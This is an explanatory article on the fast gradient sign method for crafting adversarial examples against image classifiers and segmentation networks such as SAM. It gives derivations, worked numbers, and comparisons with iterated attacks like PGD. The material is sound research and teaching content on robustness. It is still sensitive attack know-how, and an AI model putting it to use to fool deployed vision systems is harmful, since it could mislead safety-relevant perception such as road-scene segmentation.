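# The fast gradient sign method: how it works, how visible its changes are, and its use against image segmentation

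## Adversarial examples, gradients and segmentation: the background

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image slightly to make a neural network misread it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount, using the network's gradient to choose the direction for each value. Researchers first used it against classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and later against segmentation networks, which label every pixel. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) used a modified version against the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which marks out an object in response to a prompt.

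### Images as numbers

An image enters a network as an array of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Software often divides these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The *ToTensor* function in PyTorch, a popular deep learning library, does this for ordinary 8-bit images. One level on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.0039 on the 0 to 1 scale.

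Papers use both scales, so the same change may be given as 8 on the 0-to-255 scale or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Some networks rescale the numbers again. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 as the size of one 8-bit step after the network's own conversion. The arrays are also large. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) worked with road photographs of 1024 by 512 pixels, each with 1,572,864 values, three per pixel.

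### What a classifier outputs, and the loss

A classifier uses this array to compute one raw score, or logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Softmax Regression*, part of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has a toy problem with greyscale images of 2 by 2 pixels and the classes cat, chicken and dog. If the logits for one such image are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and their sum is 11.21. The probabilities are then 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so the predicted label is "cat".

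A loss is a single number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For the toy image, the loss is −ln(0.659), or 0.42, if the true class is cat, and about 2.3 if it is dog. The loss is 0 when the true class gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

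Accuracy would be a poor substitute because it changes only when a different class ranks first, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't cause that. Squared error can be the same for a right and a wrong prediction. Fleuret, in *Cross-entropy loss*, compares the raw outputs (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1) when the correct output is (1, 0, 0). Both have a mean squared error of 1, although the first picks the right class decisively and the second ranks it last.

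### The input gradient

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and computes how fast the loss would change with each weight. The same calculation can continue to the pixels. To visualise image classifiers, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the trained weights fixed and differentiated a class score with respect to the image. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel value at once. An attacker would normally differentiate the loss in the same way, and the result is called the input gradient.

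The toy classifier shows what one entry of it means. Suppose that the classifier is linear, and that one of its four pixel values, on the 0 to 1 scale, enters the cat, chicken and dog logits with weights 1, −1 and 0.5. For cross-entropy after softmax, the derivative is each weight times the gap between the predicted probability and the correct one (1 for cat, 0 for the others), added up:

1 × (0.659 − 1) + (−1) × 0.242 + 0.5 × 0.099 = −0.534

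Brightening this pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0053, and darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about as much. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail would darken it.

For a deep network, this arithmetic holds only close to the image in question, since the gradient is a straight-line approximation to a curved function. Each entry in the gradient has a size and a sign. Simonyan and colleagues used only the sizes to map the pixels that most affect a class score, while FGSM uses only the signs.

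### Adversarial examples and the discovery of 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. It credits Biggio and colleagues with finding in 2013 that gradients could guide the search for such inputs, and Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) with finding the same thing independently that year. The second group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and showed the effect in deep image classifiers.

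Given an image x with values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the network assigns l to x + r and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution to this optimisation problem is hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum, c times the size of r plus the loss for label l, and searched for the smallest c at which the minimising r made the network assign l to x + r. They used L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimisation routine that evaluates the gradient repeatedly as it approaches a minimum.

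It worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, classified them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change, which is how the paper defines distortion in its other experiments, it amounts to less than 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

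Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. The damage therefore depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

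They also found that examples made for one network could fool another, a property now known as transfer. To rule out shared training data as the cause, they trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST. Examples with changes just large enough to fool the original network rarely fooled a network trained on the other half, which got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that strength.

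The repeated search was slow. Arnab and colleagues put the time for a single attack at several minutes, and Goodfellow and colleagues say training networks on adversarial examples was not yet practical because the search took so much computation. FGSM replaced it with a single step based on the sign of the gradient.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute input gradients. Jankowski and colleagues define the term by access to the weights. NIST requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls an attack "gray-box" if the attacker has the weights but not the data. This difference doesn't matter for FGSM, because the architecture and weights are enough to compute the gradient.

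A black-box attacker can usually only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries. If it returns only a label, the attacker can use other search methods, and according to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, use its gradients to make adversarial examples, and rely on those examples transferring to the target system. Plain FGSM is a white-box method, but the attacker can apply it to the substitute model.

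White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but NIST defends studying them as a test against the worst case. Its survey of real incidents includes a commercial detector of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. This evidence comes from only one detector, but it suggests that white-box results are a better guide to a model's weaknesses than to what attackers currently do.

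Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong output, to make the model produce it. In segmentation, that output can be an entire mask. The 2013 images misclassified as ostriches came from a targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, because any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

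### Three measures of change

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image in three ways. For example, if an image has three greyscale pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200, and an altered copy has the values 103, 150 and 196, the changes are +3, 0 and −4.

- L0 is the number of values that changed, which is 2.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, √(3² + 0² + 4²), which is 5.
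- L∞, the max norm, is the largest change to any single value, which is 4.

On the 0 to 1 scale, L0 is still 2, L2 becomes 0.0196 and L∞ becomes 0.0157. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner use L0 for the number of pixels in which any of the three values has changed.

The choice of measure affects which changes an attack makes. Under a max norm limit of 4, the attacker in the example could also have moved the middle pixel by 4 and stayed within the limit, so it makes sense for a method designed for that limit to move all the values. The measures can also rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Moving each of the 1,572,864 values in a road photograph by one level gives a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean length of about 1,254, while moving a single value by 200 levels gives 200 on both measures. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

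### Segmentation

A segmentation network classifies each pixel separately. On Cityscapes, a standard collection of road scenes with 19 classes such as road and car, an image of 1024 by 512 pixels requires 524,288 predictions, each with its own 19 logits and softmax. Arnab and colleagues describe the usual training loss as an independent cross-entropy at each pixel. The average of these terms is a single number, as it is for a classifier, so one backward pass yields an input gradient. Attacks designed for classifiers therefore apply to segmentation without new mathematics.

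Some networks, such as SAM, produce masks instead of class labels. A mask marks each pixel as either part of the object or not, so the network needs only one logit z per pixel. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns this logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. With a cut-off at 0.5, the mask consists of the pixels with positive logits. The sigmoid curve is steepest at 0 and flattens towards both ends. At a logit of 6, the probability is 0.998 and the slope is about a hundredth of its value at 0, so a small change in the logit hardly changes the probability.

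The standard score for comparing two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the true mask in a 4 by 4 image covers the first three columns of the top two rows, and the predicted mask covers the last three columns of the same rows. Each mask has 6 pixels. They share 4 and together cover 8, so the IoU is 4/8, or 0.5. The share of correctly labelled pixels is higher, at 12 out of 16, or 75%. If the same two masks were in a 100 by 100 image, the IoU would still be 0.5, but the share of correctly labelled pixels would rise to 99.96% because nearly all of the image is background.

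The mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over classes or masks. Jankowski and colleagues used it to compare SAM's masks for ordinary street photographs with its masks for the same scenes after software had added bad weather. With no attacker involved, the mean IoU was 0.87 for snow and 0.39 for night combined with raindrops on the windscreen.

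## How the signed gradient step works

From an image x with the correct label y, FGSM produces the altered image

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed, and ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is exactly zero. In this untargeted form, each pixel value then moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

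### Deriving the formula

Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε and wants the change η that raises the loss the most. The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values, so finding the true maximum is hard. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation around the original image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

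Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the input gradient and η₁ to ηₙ are the changes to the pixel values. J(x) is fixed, so only the sum matters. Each term in the sum involves a single pixel value, and the limit ε also applies to each value separately, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit allows, which makes the term equal to ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every pixel gives the FGSM step, with a predicted gain in loss of

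ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Suppose an image has three pixel values and the gradient is (0.5, −0.02, 0.1), measured per level on the 0 to 255 scale. With ε = 2, the step is (+2, −2, +2), and the predicted gain is 2 × (0.5 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 1.24. The first pixel contributes 1.00 of this and the second only 0.04, yet both move by two levels. A max norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving the second pixel doesn't reduce how far the first can move, and leaving the second unchanged would lose 0.04 of the predicted gain.

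For a deep network, 1.24 would be an estimate, and a larger step might raise the loss by more or less than the straight line predicts. For logistic regression, a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, FGSM gives the most damaging change possible within the limit. The loss depends on the image only through the score and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the change that shifts the score furthest in that direction also raises the loss most. The predicted gain still isn't exact, because the loss is a curve.

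In this case, the gradient has the same signs as the weights, reversed for one of the two classes, so every image of a class gets the same pattern of changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale.

### The signed step and the raw gradient

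A step along the gradient would change each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. In the three-pixel example, scaling the gradient so that the largest change is two levels gives the step (2, −0.08, 0.4), with a predicted gain of 1.04. This is less than the signed step's 1.24 because two of the pixels hardly change.

If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, the raw gradient gives the larger predicted gain. The signed step (+2, −2, +2) has a length of √12, or 3.46. A raw-gradient step of the same length is (3.39, −0.14, 0.68), with a predicted gain of 1.77. It concentrates the change on the first pixel, where the loss is most sensitive, but exceeds the max norm limit of 2. Under a linear approximation of the loss, the signed step is therefore the best attack for a max norm limit, and a step along the raw gradient is the best for a Euclidean limit.

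Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards differences smaller than one level, so a classifier should not respond to a change that stays below that size at every pixel. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". A change to one corner pixel has the same max norm as an equal change to every pixel, although a person would not rate them the same. Tanay and Griffin used Euclidean length instead, and so moved images along the raw weight vector of their linear classifiers.

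Printed versions of the formula sometimes leave out symbols. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely shared set of attack programs. Its equation for FGSM omits the sign function, so taken literally it gives a raw-gradient step instead of a signed one. The 2014 paper's formula for the linear case mistakenly omits ε, although the next sentence includes it.

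### Why many small changes add up

The predicted gain is a sum over all the pixel values, so it can be large even when ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a linear score, in which each of n pixel values has a weight and the average absolute value of the weights is m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n. The max norm of the change is ε regardless of n.

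A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of one level (ε = 1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale), the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a logit that feeds a sigmoid, a shift of this size could raise it from −3 to 2.9, and the probability from 0.05 to 0.95. Changing a single input value of average weight from black to full brightness would shift the score by only 0.01.

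Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level, and the weights are all equal in size, the typical shift is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

That is 388 times smaller than the shift from the signed step, and it is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. This is why the Gaussian noise in the 2013 experiments did so much less damage than weaker adversarial changes. Training on random noise also does little to protect a network against FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without this training.

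A linear model responds to whatever part of the image lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the picture is far stronger. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture.

### Steering towards a chosen label

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label y with the chosen wrong label t and changes the plus sign to a minus:

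x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The step now lowers the loss for label t, which makes the network more likely to predict it. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical, since lowering the probability of one label raises that of the other. With three or more, the two steps can move individual pixels in opposite directions.

The toy classifier for cats, chickens and dogs gives an example. An untargeted attacker would darken the pixel with weights 1, −1 and 0.5. If the attacker wants the answer "dog" instead, the derivative of the loss, with the same probabilities as before, is

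1 × 0.659 + (−1) × 0.242 + 0.5 × (0.099 − 1) = −0.0335

Brightening the pixel lowers this loss, so the targeted attacker brightens it. The probability of "dog" rises slightly because its logit goes up while the logit for "chicken" goes down. If the target were "chicken", the derivative would be about +1.47 and the attacker would darken the pixel instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues started with images of random noise and took a single step towards a chosen class, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They counted a success when the network classified the image as the chosen class with at least 50% confidence. The step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. The formula in their text uses the raw gradient, but the caption to their pictures describes a signed step, so it isn't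 clear which produced these rates. They also warn that the method may work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise another's score.

### Clipping, rounding and pixels that stay put

The formula can produce pixel values outside the valid range. If a pixel is at 250 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 8, an upward step gives 258, which an 8-bit file can't store. The usual fix is to clip the result to the valid range, so this pixel stops at 255 and moves by only 5. Papernot and colleagues offer clipping as an option in their library.

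Clipping never lengthens a pixel's move, because the original value was already in range, so the max norm of the change stays within ε. The clipped step is still the best one under the linear approximation, since the attacker still moves each pixel separately, as far as it can go in the direction that increases the loss. Clipping does make the predicted increase smaller, and the reduction can be considerable for MNIST, where almost every value is close to 0 or 1. A black pixel that FGSM would darken doesn't change at all, and neither does a white one that it would brighten.

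Saving the image as 8-bit rounds each value to a whole level. An ε of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale is 2.55 levels, so values that started on whole levels move by 3. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so rounding would return every value to where it began and undo the attack. Papernot and colleagues note that some changes large enough to fool a model that reads 32-bit numbers are too small to store in an 8-bit image.

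FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero. In a linear classifier, this happens when the pixel's weight is zero. In a deep network, it happens when every route from the pixel to the output passes through an inactive unit. If the network is so confident that the computer rounds every gradient entry to zero, FGSM returns the original image, although another method might still find an adversarial example nearby.

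### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several networks, including two maxout networks and a radial basis function (RBF) network. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF network gives a class a high probability only when the image is close to a stored template.

| Images | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
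| MNIST | Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network of this kind misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary MNIST digits. Combining networks helped little against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member.

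The values of ε are on different scales. For MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 levels out of 255, which is a large change. The paper's justification is that each pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 images had first been converted to values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

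In the best-known result, GoogLeNet classified a photograph differently after a step of 0.007, or one 8-bit level. This shows that such a small step can work on a large photograph, but one example doesn't give an error rate. All of these figures come from networks with no defence against the attack and are mainly of historical interest.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested, in contrast, that these examples might lie in rare pockets that only a very irregular function would have, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. Designers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. The common rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs on unchanged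 and replaces negative ones with zero. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the effects of many small changes add up in a deep network almost as they do in a weighted sum.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes the method's success as evidence that neural networks behave roughly linearly, because the method is derived from a linear approximation. The paper also plots the ten logits of a maxout network against ε as an MNIST image of a 4 is moved along its FGSM direction. The curves consist of visibly straight pieces, and the wrong label holds over a wide range of ε, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

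Their third argument was based on how adversarial examples transfer between models. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the simpler model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3% of the time. They concluded that the maxout network had learned something close to a linear classifier trained on the same data, but acknowledged that this doesn't explain all of its mistakes.

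The straight pieces are weaker evidence than they look, because a maxout network, like a ReLU network, is piecewise linear by construction. Both kinds of network divide the space of images into regions, with an exactly linear response inside each region and a different slope across each border. How far the response departs from a straight line between an image and its adversarial version depends on how many borders lie between them and how much the slope changes along the way.

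*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all the borders between linear regions that a straight line crosses in a piecewise linear network. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to two lines from the same test image, one to an FGSM version that the network misclassified and the other to a randomly altered version at the same distance.

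The FGSM lines crossed many regions, and usually more than the random lines did. On one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's two image collections, the FGSM lines for normally trained networks crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random lines. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more regions than a random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur say this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

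They also acknowledge that the assumption in this strict form is "stronger than necessary", because a line can cross many borders and still have nearly the same slope throughout. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the regions along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%. This result is more damaging because it shows that the straight-line approximation describes these networks poorly over the length of an FGSM step, so the predicted gain can be far from the true one.

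But FGSM can succeed even when the prediction is poor. Suppose that the gradient in the three-pixel example changes from (0.5, −0.02, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.9) partway through the step. This change is 258% of the original gradient's length. The step still moves the pixels by equal amounts in the directions +, − and +, so the loss now rises in proportion to 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.0, compared with 0.62 at the start. The loss is rising faster than predicted, even though the second pixel is now moving in the wrong direction. FGSM only needs the loss to rise on balance along the line of the step, which is a much weaker condition than the loss being linear throughout the neighbourhood of the image.

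In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) proved a theorem using this weaker condition, which requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. They showed that in networks with random weights, as they are before training, a single gradient step reverses the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, while the step's length becomes negligible compared with the input's. The network's width must also grow without limit, but it can do so at any rate. The theorem concerns the raw gradient and Euclidean length, and it does not directly apply to trained networks or the signed step.

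### Does a high dimension explain it?

Tanay and Griffin dispute the other half of the 2014 explanation, which relies on the number of pixels, n. They accept that the shift in a linear score grows in proportion to n, but point out that the score itself may grow just as fast, which would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear classifier at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers misread 99% of the digits, they needed changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

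Enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding new content, so neighbouring values and their weights still agree and the score grows with n. With the random weights that Montanari and Wu studied, the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the score grows only with the square root of n and the shift from a signed step overtakes it as n increases. The effect of a shift therefore depends on the usual size of the logits as well as the number of pixels. In the example with 150,528 values, a shift of 5.9 is serious if logits are normally around 3 and trivial if they are in the hundreds.

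Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by shifting the right half past grey towards the other colour, and by then a person would agree with the new label. The classifier is linear and each image has 10,000 values, so linearity and high dimensionality are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

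Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can pass very close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the training images hardly vary. This tilt barely affects accuracy on ordinary images, so normal training doesn't prevent it. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the effect.

### Slope matters more than straightness

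Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a path of the same length crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to withstand attack than in normally trained ones. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is awkward for the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

Researchers have since used linearity to improve robustness. *SORA* (2026) describes a method by Rocamora and colleagues called Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), which supports training on adversarial examples. ELLE picks two random points within ε of an image and a third on the line between them. It then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value predicted by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two.

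For an exactly linear function, FGSM increases the output by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If those entries are tiny, an attacker can barely change the output, so a linear function can still be hard to attack. Linearity makes the effect of the step predictable, but the step is harmful only when the slope is steep. Normal training doesn't limit the slope around each image.

This also affects how to interpret newer evidence for the linear view. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies "unlearnable" data, meaning training images altered so that networks learn little of use from them. Seven existing methods of making such data all left networks more vulnerable to FGSM, and the paper takes this as a sign that the networks had become more linear. But steeper slopes could produce the same vulnerability, so a measurement based on FGSM can't distinguish them from greater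 linearity.

### What later theory adds

The linear account explains how a gradient step causes errors better than it explains why the gradient points where it does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the gradient's direction to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but a network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps it predict the label.

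The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The small changes must have carried real information about the classes. Another experiment filtered the training images to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced a somewhat robust network. Since the training method hadn't changed, the linear parts of a network can't be the whole cause of its vulnerability to small changes.

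Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out other causes, and later work has proposed some. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, so a change aimed at one disturbs others. On this account, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the pattern of overlaps determines which directions are sensitive. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews the proposed causes and lists local linearity alongside non-robust features, the shape of the decision boundary and large input gradients.

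In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and searched for images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions these images fill. For a standard ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, they filled more than 130,000 dimensions, while natural photographs of a single class filled about 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a short step from a photograph of one thing can reach the set of images that the network classifies as another.

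In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension, as this account predicts. This is a correlation, and the mathematical argument for a causal link uses simple ellipsoids in place of real class regions. In this account, however, the number of pixels matters even if the network isn't linear.

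## Why one step is fast, and what it gives up in strength

FGSM needs only one input gradient per image. A forward pass computes the loss, a backward pass computes the gradient, and the remaining arithmetic takes almost no time. An attack that repeats the step T times needs T passes of each kind. The repeated attack is usually stronger, because the gradient at the original image can poorly approximate how the loss changes even a short distance away.

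### Counting the cost

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counted the passes and measured the run times of 20 attacks, many of them in several software libraries. Each attack was allowed up to 2,000 passes per image. FGSM used more than two passes because the benchmark ran it repeatedly to find the smallest ε that worked.

The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack. PGD and APGD are iterated forms of FGSM, explained below. The last column compares each attack with an ideal one, which combines the best result that any method found for each image. It gives the accuracy the attack removes, summed over a range of values of ε, divided by the same sum for the ideal attack.

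| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Run time (seconds) | Damage compared with the ideal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 | 20 | 1.1 | 62.1% |
| PGD | 1,000 | 990 | 37.1 | 97.3% |
| APGD | 910 | 890 | 197.7 | 99.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner (max norm) | 1,291 | 622 | 1,393.2 | 61.7% |

PGD made 33 times as many passes as FGSM and took 34 times as long when each attack ran in its fastest library. Other libraries took 17 to 18 seconds for FGSM and up to 326 seconds for PGD, so the quality of the code can affect speed as much as the choice of attack.

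Carlini and Wagner's attack, much like the L-BFGS method of 2013, balances keeping the change small against fooling the network. It repeats the whole search for several weightings of these two goals, and most implementations default to 10,000 steps per search. Cinà and colleagues shortened this process to fit their limit, which may explain the attack's low score in the table.

FGSM's speed matters most in adversarial training, where the attack runs on every batch of training images. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a large image classifier on the Caltech256 photographs took 2.26 hours with ordinary images, 3.85 hours with FGSM and 13.50 hours with a seven-step attack.

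Each batch needs one pair of passes to update the weights, plus one pair for each attack step. That makes two pairs with FGSM and eight with the seven-step attack, a ratio of 4. Zhao and Bagchi measured an average ratio of 4.0 over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods.

### How a single step goes wrong

Suppose that an attacker changes two pixel values by a and b levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and that the loss rises by

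0.3a + 0.08b − 0.05ab

The last term makes the effect of each pixel depend on the other, as in a deep network. At the original image, a and b are both 0 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.08). Both entries are positive, so FGSM with ε = 8 raises both pixels by 8 levels. The predicted increase in loss is 8 × 0.38 = 3.04, but the true change is 2.4 + 0.64 − 3.2 = −0.16, so the attack slightly lowers the loss.

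The gradient for the second pixel is 0.08 − 0.05a, which turns negative when a exceeds 1.6, so the sign computed at the original image was wrong for most of the step. A step of 4 levels would have raised the loss by 0.72, more than the larger step did, so a larger ε can make FGSM weaker.

Zhao and Bagchi observed a similar drop in accuracy in real classifiers. They compared the changes that FGSM and a seven-step attack made to the same images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. As ε grew, the similarity fell, and FGSM reached a smaller share of the loss that the seven-step attack reached. At ε = 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the usual range for adversarial training, the two attacks were still close.

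### Iterated FGSM and PGD

The remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new image and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this in 2016 as the Basic Iterative Method (BIM). With N steps of size α, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image xᵢ and move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
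3. Clip each value to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been N steps, and return the last image.

As a formula, with Π standing for the clipping in step 3, each round is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵢ, y)))

N times α must be at least ε for any pixel to reach the limit. In the two-pixel example with ε = 8 and α = 2, the attack corrects the second pixel's direction after one step.

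| Step | Gradient before the step | Changes after the step (a, b) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.08) | (2, 2) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.02) | (4, 0) | 1.20 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.12) | (6, −2) | 2.24 |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.22) | (8, −4) | 3.68 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.32) | (8, −6) | 4.32 |
| 6 | (0.6, −0.32) | (8, −8) | 4.96 |

In the fifth and sixth steps, clipping holds the first pixel at 8. The final rise of 4.96 is the largest possible within the limit in this example, but in a real network the attack can stop at a local maximum.

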